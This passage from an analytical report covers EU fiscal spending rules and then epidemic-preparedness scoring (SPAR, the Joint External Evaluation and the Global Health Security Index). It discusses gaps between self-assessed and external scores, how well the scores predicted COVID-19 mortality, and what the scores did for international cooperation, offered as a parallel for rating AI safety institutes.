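In 2024 the EU changed how it applies the limit. The treaties still contain the 3 and 60 per cent figures, but ministers now judge countries mainly by the growth of their net spending, which leaves out items such as interest payments. Each government agrees on a spending path for four years, or up to seven if it promises certain reforms and investments. Governments control their spending more directly than their deficits, which grow in a recession even if policy stays the same. Each path also takes account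 of expected stock-flow adjustments, so borrowing outside the deficit is harder to ignore. However, the paths depend on forecasts, so governments have a reason to argue for optimistic ones.

Since 2025 the EU has also let countries apply for an exemption for defence spending. Those that obtain it may exceed their spending paths by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year for four years. Germany, long a defender of strict rules, was among those that applied. The members had strong reasons to rearm after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a rule that stopped them would probably not have lasted. But the exemption gives governments a reason to classify a road or a helicopter as military. Eurostat, which found in 2004 that Greece had left military equipment out of its accounts, now also has to check whether countries are overstating their defence spending.

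## Common scores for national readiness against epidemics

A common score can mislead even when everyone who compiles it is honest, unlike the Greek officials who hid part of their deficit. Governments began measuring their readiness for epidemics with a shared questionnaire in 2010, and ten years later COVID-19 let researchers compare the scores with how countries fared. These scores are the closest parallel to a common metric of how well prepared AI safety institutes are.

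The International Health Regulations are a legally binding agreement that requires 196 states to be able to detect, report and respond to health threats that could cross borders. The current version dates from 2005 and gave states until mid-2012 to comply. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 2016, after two extensions, only a third of states claimed to have complied.

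### Three ways to score a country

States must report their own progress to the World Health Organization (WHO) every year. They use a tool called SPAR (State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting), which replaced the original questionnaire in 2018. For each indicator, such as laboratory capacity or emergency planning, officials choose one of five levels. Each level lists what the country must have in place (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*).

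WHO added the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in 2016. Governments volunteer for the evaluation and begin by scoring themselves. A team of about 8 to 12 foreign experts then spends a week reviewing the evidence, visiting sites and talking to officials. The two sides work out the scores together. Scores run from 1, "no capacity", to 5, "sustainable capacity". Researchers often multiply them by 20 to get a score out of 100, so a country with no capacity still gets 20.

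The third instrument, the Global Health Security Index, uses public information, so it does not depend on a government's cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Their researchers answer 140 questions about each country. Besides health services, the Index covers the "risk environment", which includes the effectiveness of government and public confidence in government. In the first edition, in 2019, the average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second.

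| | SPAR | JEE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the scores | The country's own officials | Officials and visiting experts | Outside researchers |
| Coverage | All 196 states, every year | Volunteers, ideally every four or five years | 195 countries |
| Scale | Five levels, converted to a score out of 100 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
| Indicators before COVID-19 | 24 | 49 | 34 |

### How far governments overrate themselves

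WHO had reason to doubt the self-assessments before it created the JEE. During the West African Ebola epidemic, its regional offices sent missions to check how well other countries could handle an imported case. In the Eastern Mediterranean region, 84 per cent of the countries visited had reported emergency plans for their ports, airports and border crossings, but the missions found such plans in only 30 per cent. All of the countries had reported having a committee to coordinate ministries, but the missions found such committees in only 25 per cent. The missions used a checklist written for Ebola, so differences in the questions may explain some of the gap.

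Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, compared the self-assessments with the first 74 published JEE reports. The outside scores were 1 to 1.5 points lower on the five-point scale, equivalent to 20 to 30 points out of 100. Large gaps were more common in highly developed countries, and civil liberties had no statistically clear effect once the researchers took development into account. This is not the pattern to expect if governments were simply lying, because the gaps should then have been largest where the press and public could least easily contradict them. The researchers suspect that highly developed countries, which have many experts of their own, interpreted the criteria differently from the outside evaluators.

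A larger comparison does not confirm the link with development. Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, compared 108 pairs of assessments from 93 countries, with both assessments in each pair completed in the same year. On average, countries' self-assessed scores were 13 points higher out of 100 than their JEE scores. The gap was about 11 points in both high-income and low-income countries, and 17 in lower-middle-income ones.

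The gap also shrank, from 20 points in 2016–17 to 8 in 2018–20 and 6 in 2022–23. Greater honesty by governments is only one possible explanation. The original questionnaire did not use the five levels, which made the early figures less comparable, and WHO later rewrote both tools to bring their definitions closer together. In the latest period, 25 of 28 matched indicators showed no statistically significant difference, but 22 pairs were too few to rule out a moderate gap. Governments may also score themselves more carefully when they expect foreign experts in the same year.

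The study included only two evaluations from the Americas. *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) offers a different check for that region by rating countries' written pandemic plans. The countries' self-assessments for 2023 tended to be higher than these ratings, though for some countries the two were close.

The JEE is not a perfect standard either. The visitors start from the country's own assessment, and the result depends partly on who is on the team. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for WHO, acknowledge that no gold standard exists. The two scores may agree because both are right, or because the visitors accepted what their hosts told them.

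### The test of COVID-19

The first comparisons with COVID-19 were embarrassing for the Index. By June 2020, the United States and the United Kingdom were among the worst-hit countries, while Jamaica and Fiji, which it had ranked among the least prepared, had virtually eliminated the virus, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both scores with reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the JEE. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 is none.) Neither score had a significant effect once they accounted for other factors, including the share of people aged 65 and over. The two scores still agreed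 with each other, with a correlation of 0.82. Agreement between two instruments is therefore weak evidence that either measures the right thing, especially as the Index borrows measures from the JEE.

Most other early studies also found that the Index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of the pandemic, called for a "fundamental reassessment" of how to measure preparedness.

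Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) replied in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* that the death figures used in the early studies were not comparable between countries. Countries with good laboratories and registries record a larger share of their deaths. They also tend to be richer and to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people.

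An invented example shows how much this can matter. Countries A and B each have 10 million people. A is well prepared and B is badly prepared, but 20 per cent of A's people are over 65, compared with 5 per cent of B's. In a reference country, the virus killed 1 per cent of people over 65 and 0.05 per cent of everyone else.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths reported | 18,000 | 3,000 |
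| Excess deaths (deaths above the number in normal times) | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| Deaths expected at the reference country's rates | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Excess deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.54 |

Country A reports six times as many deaths from the disease as country B, largely because B detects only one in five of its own. Comparing excess deaths instead removes most of that difference, since a country can count them without diagnosing anyone. Adjusting for age as well shows that A did about twice as well as B.

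Ledesma and colleagues calculated the same ratio for 183 countries, with the United States as the reference, using estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre. The correlation between Index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before the correction for age, which could easily be chance, and −0.39 after it, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. The relation remained when they took national income into account. Index scores still left about 85 per cent of the variation between countries unexplained.

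*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), a follow-up by Ledesma and others, made the two corrections one at a time, using deaths in the first 300 days after each country's first reported case. For each extra 10 per cent on the Index, reported death rates were 3 per cent higher. Death rates were 7 per cent lower after correcting for missing data, and 10 per cent lower after also correcting for age. Only the last result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

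Timing also mattered, because the studies of mid-2020 judged the Index on only the first few months of a pandemic that lasted years. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (correlation 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (correlation −0.55).

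### What remains in dispute

The result of Ledesma and colleagues depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. When they repeated the analysis with figures from WHO and The Economist instead of IHME's, the relation disappeared. The estimates differ most for countries that score below 40 on the Index, where IHME's are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that WHO and The Economist rely too heavily on official counts, and cite a study in Zambia that tested people after death and found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the government had reported.

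The correction for age is sound, but the evidence that preparedness saved lives worldwide is still weak where the records are poorest. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, which describes IHME's method, used national death records from only 74 countries and territories and filled in the rest with a statistical model. If such a model predicts more deaths where health services are weak, a comparison with preparedness scores will partly reproduce that assumption. Three of the eight researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the Index.

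Correcting for age also makes less difference in some groups of countries. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) found that it hardly changed the ranking of the selected countries, perhaps because their populations were similar in age. Geography matters too. A briefing by PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that higher Index scores were strongly related to lower mortality outside islands, but not meaningfully related to it among islands. An island can keep a virus out by closing its borders, whatever its score.

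The part of the Index that best predicted mortality, the risk environment, has little to do with public health agencies. Its score had a correlation of −0.59 with mortality, and it was the only category that still predicted lower mortality with the WHO and Economist figures. Ledesma and colleagues analysed each category separately, so their results can't show whether laboratories and emergency plans made any difference beyond what good government would have achieved anyway. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, incorrectly write that Ledesma and colleagues controlled for the other categories.

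### A correct score for the wrong thing

The United States had the highest Index score but ranked only 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted mortality. Ledesma and colleagues blame differing state policies, rules that delayed testing and mixed messages to the public. The score may have accurately measured the country's resources, including its laboratories and plans, but been a poor guide to whether its leaders would use them well.

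The problem with the American score was construct validity, or whether the score measured readiness for an epidemic. An audit could have confirmed every answer behind the score without revealing this problem, whereas auditors with access to Greece's accounts could correct its false deficit figures. Outside assessment is the usual remedy for flattering self-reports, but it does not fix poor construct validity, and the Index was already an outside assessment.

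Stoto and colleagues think critics ask too much of the scores. They say the tools were meant to find gaps that countries need to fill, and that laboratories and plans are necessary for a good response even if they do not guarantee one. They also argue that countries cannot hold one another accountable for good leadership or public trust. This is a fair defence of SPAR and the JEE, which WHO did not design for ranking countries. It is less convincing for the Index, which published a ranking and called the countries at the top "most prepared", so readers could hardly avoid treating it as a prediction.

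### What the scores did for cooperation

The scores seem to have been more successful as a basis for joint work. Each JEE report ends with three to five priorities for each of its 19 areas. The government is then expected to write a costed national action plan, and WHO runs a website where donors can see the gaps and who is already paying to fill them. Some countries have formed pairs, with one giving the other technical help. By 2017 about 400 experts were listed as available for visits, so specialists regularly saw how other countries worked.

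The scoring also brings together officials who might otherwise not meet. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes a yearly workshop in Sierra Leone, where staff from human health, animal health, the environment and national security meet for two or three days. Small groups discuss the evidence for each score and present it to everyone for agreement. The discussion may be more useful than the score, because officials learn about gaps in other services. A laboratory head might learn, for example, that the border service has no plan.

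It is harder to say whether this made countries safer. Bell and colleagues described the system in its second year, and many of them worked for the American and international agencies that had built it. Ledesma and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because one Index indicator covers whether a country has undergone such external evaluations. Countries that did better on this indicator had slightly higher mortality, but the relation disappeared after an adjustment for income, so this check gives no evidence of either harm or benefit.

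Aid money also gives governments a reason to distort their scores, sometimes downwards. A country that wants help with its laboratories benefits from a low score before the grant and a higher one afterwards. The donor also wants the score to rise, to show that its money worked. Razavi and colleagues, who worked on a British aid project in this field, suggested using self-assessments to track the progress of such projects between JEEs. They acknowledged that countries may score themselves too generously and that a higher score would not prove the project had caused the improvement.

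The peer review was also less mutual than its name suggests. More than 100 countries had completed a JEE by 2021, but most were low- and middle-income, according to *Governing and Measuring Health Security*. Many rich countries that sent experts and money did not invite a review themselves. If they had, reviewers would probably have rated their capacity highly, as the Index did.

### Changes since the pandemic

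WHO revised SPAR in 2021, increasing its indicators from 24 to 35, and revised the JEE in 2022. The new JEE covers support for vulnerable groups more fully. WHO also split some indicators that had combined two subjects, such as infection control in hospitals and the monitoring of infections caught there. These changes made the two tools easier to compare, raising the number of matching indicators from 11 in 2016–17 to 28 in 2022–23.

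The Index's producers reviewed their 2019 edition against the pandemic and published a new edition with 37 indicators in 2021. The highest score fell to 75.9, but the United States again ranked first.

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 and adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in 2025. Bishowkarma and colleagues expect SPAR and the JEE, now better aligned, to support both. But closer agreement between the two tools does not show that either predicts how a country will cope. *Learning from COVID-19*, a 2025 systematic review, found that high self-assessment scores did not mean effective crisis management. It recommended that future versions measure how a system operates and adapts under pressure.

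WHO's monitoring framework already includes simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies, which can show how well a country carries out its plans. In an exercise, a ministry has to act on its written plan, and observers can see whether participants know who is in charge. The results are mostly descriptions, which are harder to add up or rank than scores from 1 to 5.
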